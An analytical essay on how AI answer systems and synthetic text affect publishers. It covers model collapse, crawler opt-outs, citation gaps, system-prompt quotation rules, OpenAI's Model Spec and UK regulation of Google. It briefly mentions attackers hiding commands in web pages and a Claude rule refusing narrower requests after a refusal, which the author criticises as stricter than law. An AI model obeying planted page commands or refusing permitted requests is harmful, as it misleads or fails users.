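The most useful evidence for developers comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Some of the training data consisted of web pages that an AI model had rewritten more clearly or as questions and answers. With plenty of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training only on ordinary web text.

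Textbooks that the AI model wrote from outlines did worse. Models trained only on these textbooks had notably higher errors, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks was still worse than plain web text. One third helped once the dataset was large enough. A likely reason is that a rewritten page keeps the facts a person put there, while a textbook written from an outline depends on what the AI model retained from training. But this was a single round of training on text that researchers had deliberately generated. It doesn't show what happens when unlabelled AI pages build up on the web over several generations of models.

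Developers can try to filter out bad AI text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering can improve a model, but that the result depends on the checker's biases. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that groups with little data of their own may filter out the variety they need. For example, a filter that selects for typical blizzard texts would throw out the one about Plymouth. Changing the training method may also help. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence. With this method, models could train on more than twice as much synthetic data before collapse began.

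Current filters let some rubbish through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched part of FineWeb, a widely used public training dataset, for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. The web crawls behind that part had captured 36 of these pages, and one ended up among its more than 443 million documents. That page included the claim that something "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". One such page is harmless. Fluent but false text is a greater concern, because filters that judge style can't detect whether a page is correct.

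Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, predict that collapse will come around 2035, but their evidence doesn't support a date. They measured how similar English Wikipedia pages were to one another in each year from 2013 and fitted a curve that rises and then levels off. The curve reaches 90% of its total rise in 2035, but it had already reached about 60% by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can't explain most of the rise. They also didn't test whether more similar pages produce a worse model.

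Pollution looks manageable for a developer that has kept text from before 2022, mixes it into every training run and filters what it adds. A new developer without such an archive is worse off, which Shumailov and colleagues call a "first mover advantage". Even for established developers, these archives protect only knowledge from before 2022.

### Text that is missing from training

Developers can also lose good text when its owners disallow crawlers, as reputable news sites are especially likely to do. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of this loss. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every page whose site disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when the page was collected. This cut the collection by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on equal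 amounts of text from the full and filtered collections. They trained another model on the filtered collection with pages from 1,158 news publishers also removed.

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% |
| Only pages whose owners allow crawling | 42.8% |
| The same, with news publishers also removed | 42.6% |

The filtered model's slight lead comes from a single test, which measures how well a model identifies the noun a pronoun refers to. On the other nine tests, it trails by about 0.3 points on average. Neither difference is large enough to mean much.

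The filtered model was weaker on facts that appear in tables and lists, and at spotting claims that someone had altered to mislead it. Medicine was the only specialised field with a consistent loss. Fan and colleagues took a filtered model trained on much more text and added the blocked medical pages at the end of its training. Its score on biomedical research questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a test of public health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding blocked news or science pages made no clear difference to the tests in those fields.

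The models also answered 1,000 factual questions about New York Times articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the difference is 14 questions and could easily be due to chance.

These findings are good evidence that developers can respect opt-outs without their models losing much general knowledge. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, removed sites that currently opt out from all their web data going back to 2013. But the experiment may underestimate the loss for larger models. Both small models scored 32% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. Models that score so close to chance have little general knowledge to lose, and Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap grows with size.

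A bigger problem is that removing a publisher's pages doesn't remove all of its reporting, because other sites republish its articles and repeat its facts. Passages matching New York Times text appeared in 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Those copies wouldn't exist if the newspaper had never done the reporting. Fan and colleagues therefore show what happens when publishers block crawlers, but not when they close.

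Thys's article on the storm is an extreme case. If the Plymouth Independent blocked crawlers, a model whose developer respected the block probably couldn't learn the storm's cost from another source. The loss wouldn't show up in any of the general tests.

### Nothing good to retrieve

An AI answer system can make up for gaps in its training by fetching web pages, but only if good pages exist. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated a web that fills up with AI-written articles. They took 1,000 questions from a standard set of search queries with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They used a small AI model to combine these pages into new articles designed to rank well in search, then added 20 of these articles per question, one at a time.

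| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten results | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |

(These results are for a standard keyword search. With an AI model ranking the pages, the AI share of the top results was similar, and accuracy rose slightly, from 68.4% to 70.2%.)

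AI-written pages took over the results and most of the citations, at the expense of the people who wrote the original pages, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before. The AI articles depended on the original pages for their accuracy. 67% of them contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the originals, presumably because each article combined several pages. The experiment shows that AI can repackage existing information well, but it didn't test what happens when nobody publishes that information.

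Yu and colleagues also added pages that an AI model had falsified by changing names and numbers. The AI ranker kept almost all of these out of the top ten. The keyword search ranked more of them that high, but the model that wrote the answers rarely cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. This test was fairly easy, because the ten original pages were always available. If the only page about a town's storm costs were false, the system would have nothing to compare it with.

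Retrieval can also make answers more alike. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked a model a question ten times, turned one of its answers into an article, and added that article to the pages the model would read in the next round. One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. At first, the names varied across the ten answers. After five rounds, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had often appeared at the start was no longer named, and another had risen from half of the answers to all of them. When Druck and Smith repeated the process, different streamers remained each time, so the final list depended a lot on chance.

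The researchers ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 80% ended with essentially the same answer every time. In their most realistic design, the model's articles competed with the original pages in a search. For questions that compare products, places or people, the share with identical lists rose from 7% to 74%. The models cited their own articles more often than expected by chance, even after the researchers adjusted for the articles' quality.

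The simulations leave out some things that would slow this down. Nobody published new human-written pages, and each AI article answered exactly the question the model would face again. Druck and Smith also excluded factual questions, since these should get the same answer every time. Their firm runs a tool for tracking prompts, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, AI-written pages are already common among the sources of AI answers. An AI-text detector classed 39% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written, and 43% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and a page AI helped write may still contain original reporting.

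Neither experiment tested questions about recent events, where the lack of a source would matter most. *When Search Eats the Web* notes that news can lose its value within hours, while an encyclopedia entry can stay useful for years. Someone could still use an archive from 2022 to learn how blizzards form, but not to find out which roads in Plymouth are closed today.

Better reasoning can't fill this kind of gap. A model might reasonably estimate from older pages about storms and town budgets that a severe blizzard costs a town of Plymouth's size a few million dollars, but many different totals would fit the same pages. Someone had to add up that storm's bills to get $2.5 million. If the system presents its estimate as fact, the resident may not notice the difference, and a website may publish it for another system to retrieve.

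New products pose a similar problem. The manufacturer's page gives a new phone's price and battery capacity, but people have to use the phone before anyone knows whether it breaks after three months. New software is easier to learn about, because an AI system with the right tools can read the code, run it and see what happens. The decline of Stack Overflow may therefore do less harm to later models than a similar decline in local news.

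### What developers can use instead

The strongest reply to all these worries is that models have become far more capable since mid-2023, the point to which Fan and colleagues date the rapid growth in sites' restrictions on access. Developers can pay publishers for text that crawlers can't reach, use existing models to write training text, and train on tasks with answers that a computer can check. For example, a developer who has programming problems and tests for them doesn't need new articles to train a model on them, because the model can attempt each problem many times while software runs the programs and rewards the ones that work.

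*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, shows how much synthetic text researchers can produce from relatively few sources. The researchers used AI models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a small number of other documents into almost 80 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of questions, answers and exercises. For arithmetic, they took about 3,000 problems, changed the numbers at random and recomputed the answers, so every new problem had a correct solution.

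A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored within 5 points of a leading model of similar size on multiple-choice tests, and within 1 point on open-ended ones, despite using far less training text. It also did much better than otherwise identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia pages or educational documents. However, the AI models that wrote the exercises had been trained on much more text, so the result doesn't show that 58,698 articles alone are enough to train such a model.

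It also shows a limit of training on synthetic text. The researchers write, "No model can report facts it never saw". They tested their largest model on 600 subjects from Wikipedia that weren't in its training articles. It declined to answer about 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects it had trained on. When it did answer, the share of its checkable claims that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. A model trained on ordinary web text declined only 7% of the new subjects and got 81% of its checkable claims right. The researchers' model did often decline to answer when it lacked the facts, which is better than inventing them.

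Models have kept improving, which is strong evidence that blocking crawlers hasn't stopped progress. It is weaker evidence that the blocked text had no value, because developers also used more computing power and better training methods. Large gains in mathematics and programming are also poor evidence that a model can answer questions about Plymouth. Licensing comes closest to solving that problem, since fees could help pay for new reporting as well as old articles. But it works only if the money reaches the newsrooms that do the reporting, and a developer may see little reason to negotiate with one that has three paid staff.

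### Which kinds of knowledge are at risk

The risk to later models is smallest in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers. Low-quality text may slow training, but developers can generate new problems and discard wrong solutions. Well-established facts about history or science are also fairly safe, because many sites repeat them and developers have old copies of those sites. Facts that appear less often are less protected.

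Medicine is somewhere in between. Fan and colleagues found a modest loss when a model couldn't train on blocked medical sites, a loss developers could recover by licensing the text. But existing text can't show whether a new drug works. Researchers have to give it to patients and publish the results. The risk for recommendations and other matters of opinion is different, because answers may still sound reasonable when they draw on a narrower range of views.

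News, local facts and experience with new products are the most exposed when sources weaken, because someone has to gather this information first-hand. Official sources can fill part of the gap, as police websites already do for questions about crime in British towns. But they cover only what officials decide to publish, and a system that relies on them alone can't check them against an independent account.

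## Designing the answer itself

The designers of an AI answer system decide how much of a reporter's article an answer repeats and whether the reader learns who wrote it. They can limit quotation and close summary, cite a source for each claim, and choose where to put links and how to word them. They can also tell users what else the source contains, leave out some detail, show no summary for certain questions, or ask users before summarising. None of this requires a court ruling or a contract with a publisher.

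The simplest way for the company to make such a choice is to write it into the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The company can rewrite the prompt at any time without retraining the model. It can also train the model on examples of the behaviour it wants, or check each draft answer with software before the user sees it.

### Limits on quotation and close summary

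A quotation limit is the easiest rule to enforce. Software can compare every run of, say, 15 words in a draft answer with the pages the system fetched, and reject the draft if it finds a match. A limit on close summary is harder to enforce, because a search for identical words misses a paraphrase. A second model could judge whether the draft follows a source article's order and emphasis, but that takes time and the model will sometimes be wrong.

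Anthropic has put both kinds of limit in its prompts, though it publishes only part of the text. The prompts it had published by October 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contain no rule on quotation or copyright. A leaked copy of the instructions for the earlier Claude 4 models contains many such rules. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks changes to these prompts, quotes them at length in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (simonw, 2025). He later found a stricter rule in the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which he describes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026).

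| | Claude 4 search rules, May 2025 (leaked) | Claude Fable 5.1 prompt, September 2026 (published) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and books | One quotation per answer, under 15 words, with a citation | No passages, "in whole or in part" |
| Song lyrics | None in any form | None, unless first published before 1929 |
| Summaries | No "displacive summaries" of 30 words or more; use much shorter, different wording | A high-level summary unless the user asks for depth |
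| If the user persists | The rules hold whatever the user says | After one refusal, Claude also refuses narrower versions of the request |

The leaked rules may have changed since 2025. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1, it described separate instructions on web search and citation that aren't in the published prompt. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one matches the leaked rules. Willison suspects that Anthropic added the 2026 ban because Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell had just sued the company over song lyrics. The timing supports this, but he is inferring the motive from outside the company.

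The 2025 rule on summaries is unusual because it is meant to prevent answers from replacing the source as well as copying it. But a word limit does little to protect a source when the reader wants only one fact from it, since a fact can be given in as few as six words, as in "The storm cost Plymouth $2.5 million." In the McGill audit of Canadian news, limits on quotation and close summary would have affected fewer than one answer in ten.

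That audit can't show whether Anthropic's rules work, because Bridgman and Owen queried the models through the companies' programming interfaces, where the prompts for Anthropic's consumer apps don't apply. In the audit, Claude's answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting 72% of the time, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 81% for Gemini.

The main drawback for users is that they sometimes need the exact words, such as what the town manager promised or how a newspaper phrased an accusation it later withdrew. Taken literally, the September 2026 rule stops Claude from quoting even one sentence of an article, even though US law often allows it. The rule's cutoff date for lyrics and poems is also more cautious than the law, since American copyright in works published in 1929 and 1930 had already expired by then. If Claude refuses to give someone a whole article and they then ask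 for one line of it, Claude will refuse again.

Limits on summaries do the most harm to people who can't easily use the original, such as those who don't read its language. Someone who has to get through a 90-page planning report also has a good reason to want more than 30 words.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes in general terms how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on its models, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that a user can override just by implying a different preference. In another section of that edition, OpenAI asks the assistant to respect creators and their intellectual property rights while staying helpful.

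OpenAI replaced its earlier Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also added guidance on using context and removed much of its detailed style advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged.

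None of the five values is specifically about creators, though two could cover them. According to Newsroom America, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both descriptions cover a newsroom that loses readers to an AI's answer, but they are too general to settle whether an answer about a storm should be one sentence or five.

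Mowshowitz notes that the root level of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy now puts more emphasis on not breaking the law, so a user shouldn't be able to talk the model into infringing copyright. But a lawful answer can still leave the reader with no need for the article. OpenAI could discourage such answers with a guideline, though users could override it by asking for more detail. A system-level rule would be firmer, but it would also restrict people who have a good reason to want a full summary.

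In the 2025 edition, text that the model fetches from a web page has no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in it unless OpenAI, the developer or the user has said to follow them. This rule makes sense because attackers hide malicious commands in web pages, but it also means that the Plymouth Independent can't limit ChatGPT to a two-sentence summary by writing a request at the top of an article.

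OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not as one for its models to pursue on their own. Under this approach, ChatGPT shouldn't decide for itself to give a resident less information so that local journalism survives.

### Crediting the pages behind an answer

To cite each claim, a system can number the passages it has fetched and have the model write a passage's number after each sentence that relies on it. Software then turns the numbers into links. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 and found that many of the pages models fetch go uncited. The answers came from LMArena, a website where two models answer the same user's question. For each answer, the researchers counted the relevant websites in the model's search log and subtracted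 the ones it cited, calling the difference the attribution gap.

| | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Google (Gemini) | Perplexity (Sonar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites read (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Websites cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no recorded search | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Expected gap on a typical current-affairs question | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

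OpenAI's gap looks tiny but is probably larger. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that weren't in its logs, and when the researchers tried OpenAI's search in its ordinary interface, they saw it visit far more websites. Strauss and colleagues think the company discloses little beyond the pages it ends up citing, so the true size of the gap is unknown.

Gemini's 92% should also be read with care, because the study counted only citations in the text of an answer. A company can also send its sources as separate data alongside the text. The McGill audit, which checked this data too, found links to Canadian news sites in 69% of Gemini's answers in February 2026. The newer model may have been better at citing, or the earlier study may have missed some links.

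If ten pages repeat one agency report, a reader gains little from seeing all ten, but the answer should credit the newsroom that did the reporting. The gap doesn't measure whether the uncited sources deserved credit, so it is the same if an answer cites a copy instead of the original.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies could do much better at citing sources if they chose to. They compared pairs of systems that had answered the same question and estimated that each extra website a system read added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model. But one Gemini model scored about 0.43, near the top, although Gemini's answers hardly ever contained a citation. This is possible because the method relates the difference in citations between two systems to the difference in websites read, so a model that never cites anything can score well if the systems it is compared with cite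 more when they read more. Perplexity's reasoning models scored about 0.44 and some of its others about 0.2, and this comparison is more convincing because Perplexity's models were presumably compared with similar systems.

The researchers propose that every system keep a standard log of the pages it retrieved, with an identifier and a relevance score for each. Anyone with access to the log could then compare the pages the system read with the pages it credited. The log would not burden users, but getting companies to agree to it would be difficult, because a company whose system reads many more pages than it credits has little reason to publish the evidence.

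Naming a source and linking to it are separate behaviors. In the McGill audit, when a question named an outlet and asked for citations, the models named that outlet in 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude) of answers. They could easily copy the name from the question, so their links are more informative. Asking for sources evidently changes what some models link to but not others. Compared with a plain question, ChatGPT's rate of linking to Canadian news sites rose from 29% to 59% and Grok's from 45% to 91%, while Gemini's stayed at 69% and Claude's went from 66% to 64%.

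Citations can also hurt a source. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that they can lead readers to blame the publisher for an AI system's mistakes. If Gemini had cited the Hungarian portal when it made up a dolphin pool, readers might have blamed the portal. The paper still recommends that companies keep attribution central to what users see, because otherwise people can no longer trace where information came from. That seems right to me as long as someone checks that the cited page supports the sentence, which Strauss and colleagues didn't test.

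A link can sit beside the sentence it supports, at the end of the answer, or behind a button. A link alone doesn't guarantee credit, as the study of Google's Wikipedia panels found. Writing "the Plymouth Independent reported" in the sentence adds only four words for the reader. But neither the Wikipedia study nor the McGill audit tested how the position or wording of a citation affects clicks, and Agarwal and Sen didn't randomise the position of overviews.

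An answer can also mention something useful in the source article that it leaves out, such as a map or a set of documents. The system usually has the article's text, so this is easy to do and adds only one sentence to the answer. The description has to be accurate. Models can invent details such as the dimensions of a pool, so they can presumably also invent a map that isn't in the article.

In its Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic already recommends DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki for people who ask about illegal drugs. Willison, who checked every earlier Claude prompt on record, says this is the first to include web addresses that don't belong to Anthropic. Willison wonders whether the sites will get noticeably more visitors. If they published their traffic, we might learn how much a standing recommendation from a chatbot increases it.

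### Showing less

A system can also hold back part of the answer. The closest evidence comes from Newscron, the Swiss news app. When it showed 98 characters of an article instead of 294, publishers gained about 16 visits for every 100 readers, but 28 of the 100 never opened the article and read only a third as much of it. Those readers were browsing the news, and someone who had asked a direct question would probably be more annoyed to get a third of the answer.

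Whether an answer can leave something out depends largely on whether the user asked for it. If a resident asks what the storm cost, an answer that doesn't mention the police cruiser is merely short. Anthropic now tells Claude in the Fable 5.1 prompt to be brief by default, for the sake of readers rather than publishers. But an answer that leaves out the $2.5 million hasn't told the resident what the storm cost.

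The option with the strongest evidence is to show no summary. Agarwal and Sen tested this and found more clicks with no clear loss of satisfaction. Their experiment hid overviews for every kind of question, but a company might prefer to hide them only where a source has a lot to lose. Google already makes a similar choice in Google Books, where it shows no snippets from dictionaries.

A system could, for instance, leave out the summary when only one of the pages it fetched contains the answer. Counting pages is unreliable, though, because ten websites may carry one reporter's story and look like ten sources. The McGill audit found that models covered distinctive reporting from paywalled outlets almost as often as from free ones (64% and 70%), in most cases because free versions existed elsewhere. The rule would suit search pages better than chatbots, because a search page still shows the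 link when the summary is removed, whereas a chatbot would become a worse search engine.

The system could also show its links first and ask whether the user wants a summary. If half of users said yes, and they were otherwise like everyone else, websites would lose about 12 clicks per 100 searches to overviews instead of the 23 in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The benefit would probably be smaller, because the people who decline are likely to be the ones who were going to click anyway. Everyone would also have to deal with an extra question.

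Anthropic's instructions tend toward the opposite approach, and two of them save the user a step. Under the leaked Claude 4 rules, Claude was to answer directly and offer to search afterwards if it was unclear whether a search was necessary. In the published prompt for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told the model to search for current news without asking permission.

### One investigation, four answers

In an invented example, a reporter at the Eastfield Ledger spends four months requesting records and obtains 140 emails from the town's water department that no other outlet has. They show that the department learned of unsafe lead levels at three of the town's seven schools on March 3, 2025, but didn't tell parents until February 4, 2026. The director says the department was waiting for a second test, but the emails show that those results arrived in May 2025. The article's best line is "For eleven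 months, the warning sat in a folder that nobody opened," and a table gives the readings from all 212 taps.

A resident asks an AI answer system when the department found out about the lead. A long close summary might begin like this and continue for 300 words:

> The water department knew on March 3, 2025, but the warning went unopened in a folder for eleven months. Emails show that three of seven schools had unsafe levels. The director says the department was waiting for a second test, but those results arrived in May...

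The resident gets the date and a lot they didn't ask for. The summary follows the article's order and repeats its best line almost word for word, so it would give the Ledger its best chance of a copyright claim. Hardly anyone who read it would still need the article. The leaked Claude 4 rules were written for answers like this one.

The short factual reply has a link on the newspaper's name:

> March 3, 2025, according to the Eastfield Ledger.

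The answer is complete and copies nothing the Ledger could own. The resident also learns which newspaper found the information. But if they only wanted the date, they have no reason to click through to the Ledger.

A teaser gives them one:

> The department knew long before it told parents. The Eastfield Ledger has the emails that show exactly when.

An answer that leaves out the date and sends the reader to the paper also copies nothing, and it might bring the paper the most visits. But it is the only one of these answers that fails the person asking, because the system has the date and a resident who hits a paywall may never get it. If the answer also implied that the system didn't have the date, that would be a lie.

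The last version gives the full answer and says what only the article can add:

> March 3, 2025, eleven months before it told parents, according to emails the Eastfield Ledger obtained. Three of the seven schools had unsafe levels. The Ledger's article lists the reading for every tap, so you can check a particular school.

I think this is the best of the four. It takes some facts from the article but none of its phrasing, and a parent has a reason to open the table. At about 40 words, it is over the limit in the leaked rules, but it probably isn't "displacive". A cap on length alone would have rejected it and accepted the teaser.

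The weakness of this answer is that the parent can follow up by asking about one school. A system that has read the table can then give the readings, leaving the parent no reason to visit the source. I'm also guessing that this answer would bring more visits than the short reply. A company could test this by giving each version to a random group of users and counting the clicks.

Now suppose the resident asks when the United States banned new lead pipes. The short answer, 1986, is enough. Hundreds of pages give the date, no newsroom depends on visits from people looking it up, and it will stay on record even if assistants repeat it. A link would still help someone who wants to check. Applying the same restraint to both questions would inconvenience many people to protect sources that are in no danger.

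### Helpfulness against restraint

An obvious objection to restraint is that it works against the user. OpenAI's new Model Spec similarly warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A system that sends people to a newspaper for their own long-term good does something similar.

I think this objection rules out the teaser but not most of the other choices. Naming the Ledger withholds nothing from the resident and helps them judge whether to believe the date, which matters more when there is only one source. Stopping after the requested fact doesn't withhold anything either, provided the system gives more when asked. The cases in between are harder. For example, a resident who asks for "everything" about the lead wants a long summary, and a designer who shortens it is putting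 the newspaper first. The company should at least say so openly.

Economists have a better argument for holding back, which is that declining to answer some questions can leave users better off later. But the users who go without answers may not be the ones who benefit, and a single company can't be sure that withholding answers will save a forum or a newsroom.

Nobody owns facts, so the Ledger has no legal claim on the date, and it would be a bad idea to change the law. But designers can do things that the law doesn't require. Historians cite each other's archival discoveries, although nobody owns those either. Since a source can't demand restraint on the grounds of ownership, the case for restraint has to rest on what it does for readers and for future reporting.

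Competition is a more serious problem. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives it as one reason for allowing developers freedom, trusting that those who "impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less ...". An answer system that withheld dates would also be less competitive. Agarwal and Sen's satisfaction ratings are weak evidence against this, because most people in their experiment hadn't noticed that anything was missing, whereas someone who tries two chatbots and gets the date from only one will notice.

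This is a reason to prefer choices that are unlikely to drive customers away. A company will probably not lose customers by naming a newspaper or mentioning a table of readings in its answers, and some users will like it better for doing so. Most people won't notice if it keeps a log of the pages read. Strauss and colleagues suggest that customers in law, medicine and finance might even pay more for it, since they need to know where information comes from. Teasers and withheld summaries would probably last only if every large company had to adopt them at once.

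The remaining objection is that people rarely click the links inside overviews. Better wording could double the clicks and still not recover most of the lost visits. A prominent credit would bring The Ledger some recognition, and perhaps a tip from a reader who remembers the name, but it would be much harder to pay for another four months of records requests that way.

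## Opt-outs and payment as alternatives to sending readers

A publisher that gets few visits from AI answers can refuse to let them use its pages, or it can ask for payment. The two are connected, because a company has little reason to pay for pages that their owners can't realistically withhold. For the first two years of AI Overviews, few websites could realistically withhold their pages from Google.

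### Why refusing Google was so costly

A site that blocked Google's main crawler would also drop out of the search results, and the Google-Extended opt-out didn't cover AI Overviews. A site could keep its text out of overviews by forbidding snippets, but then its ordinary links lost their snippets too. PPC Land (2026) describes this as an all-or-nothing choice. Axel Springer's retreat in Germany had shown how much losing snippets could hurt a publisher.

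Chatbot companies without a big search engine have no such hold over a site.

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK. On June 3, 2026, the CMA used this power for the first time, in a decision called *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

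### What the UK requires

Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding, in its search features and in other products such as Gemini. Training includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text), which the CMA added after publishers warned that Google could use it to get around an opt-out from grounding. Google doesn't have to remove pages from models it has already trained. It may also use a public dataset that contains a withheld page if whoever compiled the dataset obtained the page legally. But it can't knowingly pay someone else to crawl the site.

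Google must not punish a site for opting out, for example by ranking it lower or removing its ordinary snippets. It may still advertise the benefits of staying in or negotiate a deal with the publisher.

AI answers in search must credit pages clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach them. Many publishers wanted the CMA to require "prominent" credit or set a minimum standard. Google replied that a stricter rule could clutter answers with dozens of irrelevant sources and reduce clicks. The CMA left the design to Google, so a small link could be enough if users can easily find and follow it.

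Google must also give publishers figures for how often it shows their pages in AI features, how many people click, and what share of viewers click. It may combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in these figures, but must separate them from ordinary search. It also has to label visits that come from AI features. A newsroom could then check whether those visitors stay longer or donate more often, without relying on Google's definition of a quality click.

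The requirement protects anyone who puts content on the web, in any country, but only for answers shown to people in the UK. It would cover the Plymouth Independent if someone in Plymouth, Devon, asked about the storm, but not if someone in Plymouth, Massachusetts, did. Google has gone further and offered its opt-out control worldwide.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 3, 2026 | The CMA imposes the requirement, and Google starts testing a control with some UK sites |
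| About September 1, 2026 | Google releases the control and its AI reports worldwide |
| December 3, 2026 | All the duties take effect except page-level control |
| January 3, 2027 | Google's first compliance report is due |
| March 3, 2027 | Google must let sites withhold single pages from AI search answers |
| October 10, 2030 | The requirement ends with Google's current designation |

By early December 2026, Google had a legal duty to offer controls for whole sites and for directories (sections of a site), credit sources, supply the figures and not retaliate. Website owners had already had the control for three months, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026).

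The figures were slower to arrive. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, a help page, describes data on how often pages appear in AI features, not on clicks. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that on November 2, a month before the deadline, Google had nothing to announce about adding more data. A publisher that had to decide that autumn whether to opt out could therefore see how often its pages appeared in Google's AI features, but not how many readers it would lose by opting out.

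### What a site gains by leaving

A site that opts out gets no visits from Google's AI features, but its ordinary search results don't change, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). Opting out doesn't remove the overview, so a single site can't expect the extra clicks that Agarwal and Sen found when they hid overviews completely. A newspaper that withholds its report of a national election loses the few clicks its citation brought and probably gains nothing, because Google can use other reports.

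The Plymouth Independent would gain more by withholding an exclusive figure, such as the storm's cost. This would work only until another website repeated the figure, because the UK requirement doesn't stop Google from using that page instead.

Page-level control suits a newsroom like this one, which could withhold its exclusive reporting and leave its event listings available. Google objected that it would have to crawl pages constantly to keep up, and that users would get inconsistent results. The CMA said it had seen no evidence that more crawling would be necessary.

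Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one without trusting Google to honour a setting. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as better controls but less proportionate. Either way, the regulator would have to check what Google did with the pages inside its systems.

### Competition cases elsewhere

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google used publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The Commission is also examining whether Google gave itself better access to content than rival AI developers could get. The investigation also covers YouTube videos. It was still open when the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research group, discussed it in *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a paper from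 the second half of 2026.

In spring 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reopened a case about Google's use of news and expanded it to include AI Overviews. ICLE describes the case as ongoing. CADE had closed it in 2024, after its economists found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took and found too little evidence that snippets kept readers away. That finding about snippets is weak evidence about AI Overviews, which give much fuller answers.

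In June 2026, PPC Land listed Penske Media's US suit over AI Overviews among current disputes. That March, a federal judge had dismissed a separate US case led by a small newspaper, the Helena World Chronicle, because the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to bring those claims). The judge didn't decide whether using publishers' work for AI training can break antitrust law.

### Ways to pay

Most of the money so far has come through negotiated licences. The AI company and the publisher agree on which articles the licence covers, whether the company may use them for training or only for answers, and how answers will credit them. In 2024 OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp that the Wall Street Journal, a News Corp newspaper, said could be worth more than $250 million over five years. An AI company can justify paying lawyers to negotiate a contract of that size, but not a separate contract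 with every newsroom that has three paid staff.

Under a revenue share, the company puts part of its income into a pool and divides it among publishers by a fixed rule. Perplexity announced one in August 2025, starting with $42.5 million, and said publishers would get 80% of the income from a new subscription. The rule matters as much as the pool's size. If a pool paid 10 cents per citation, a newsroom cited 200 times a month would get $20 a month.

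Shutterstock, which licenses stock images, shares some of its income from AI developers with contributors in proportion to how much each has contributed. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) warns that paying by volume may encourage people to submit large amounts of AI-generated work, unless the company can detect it.

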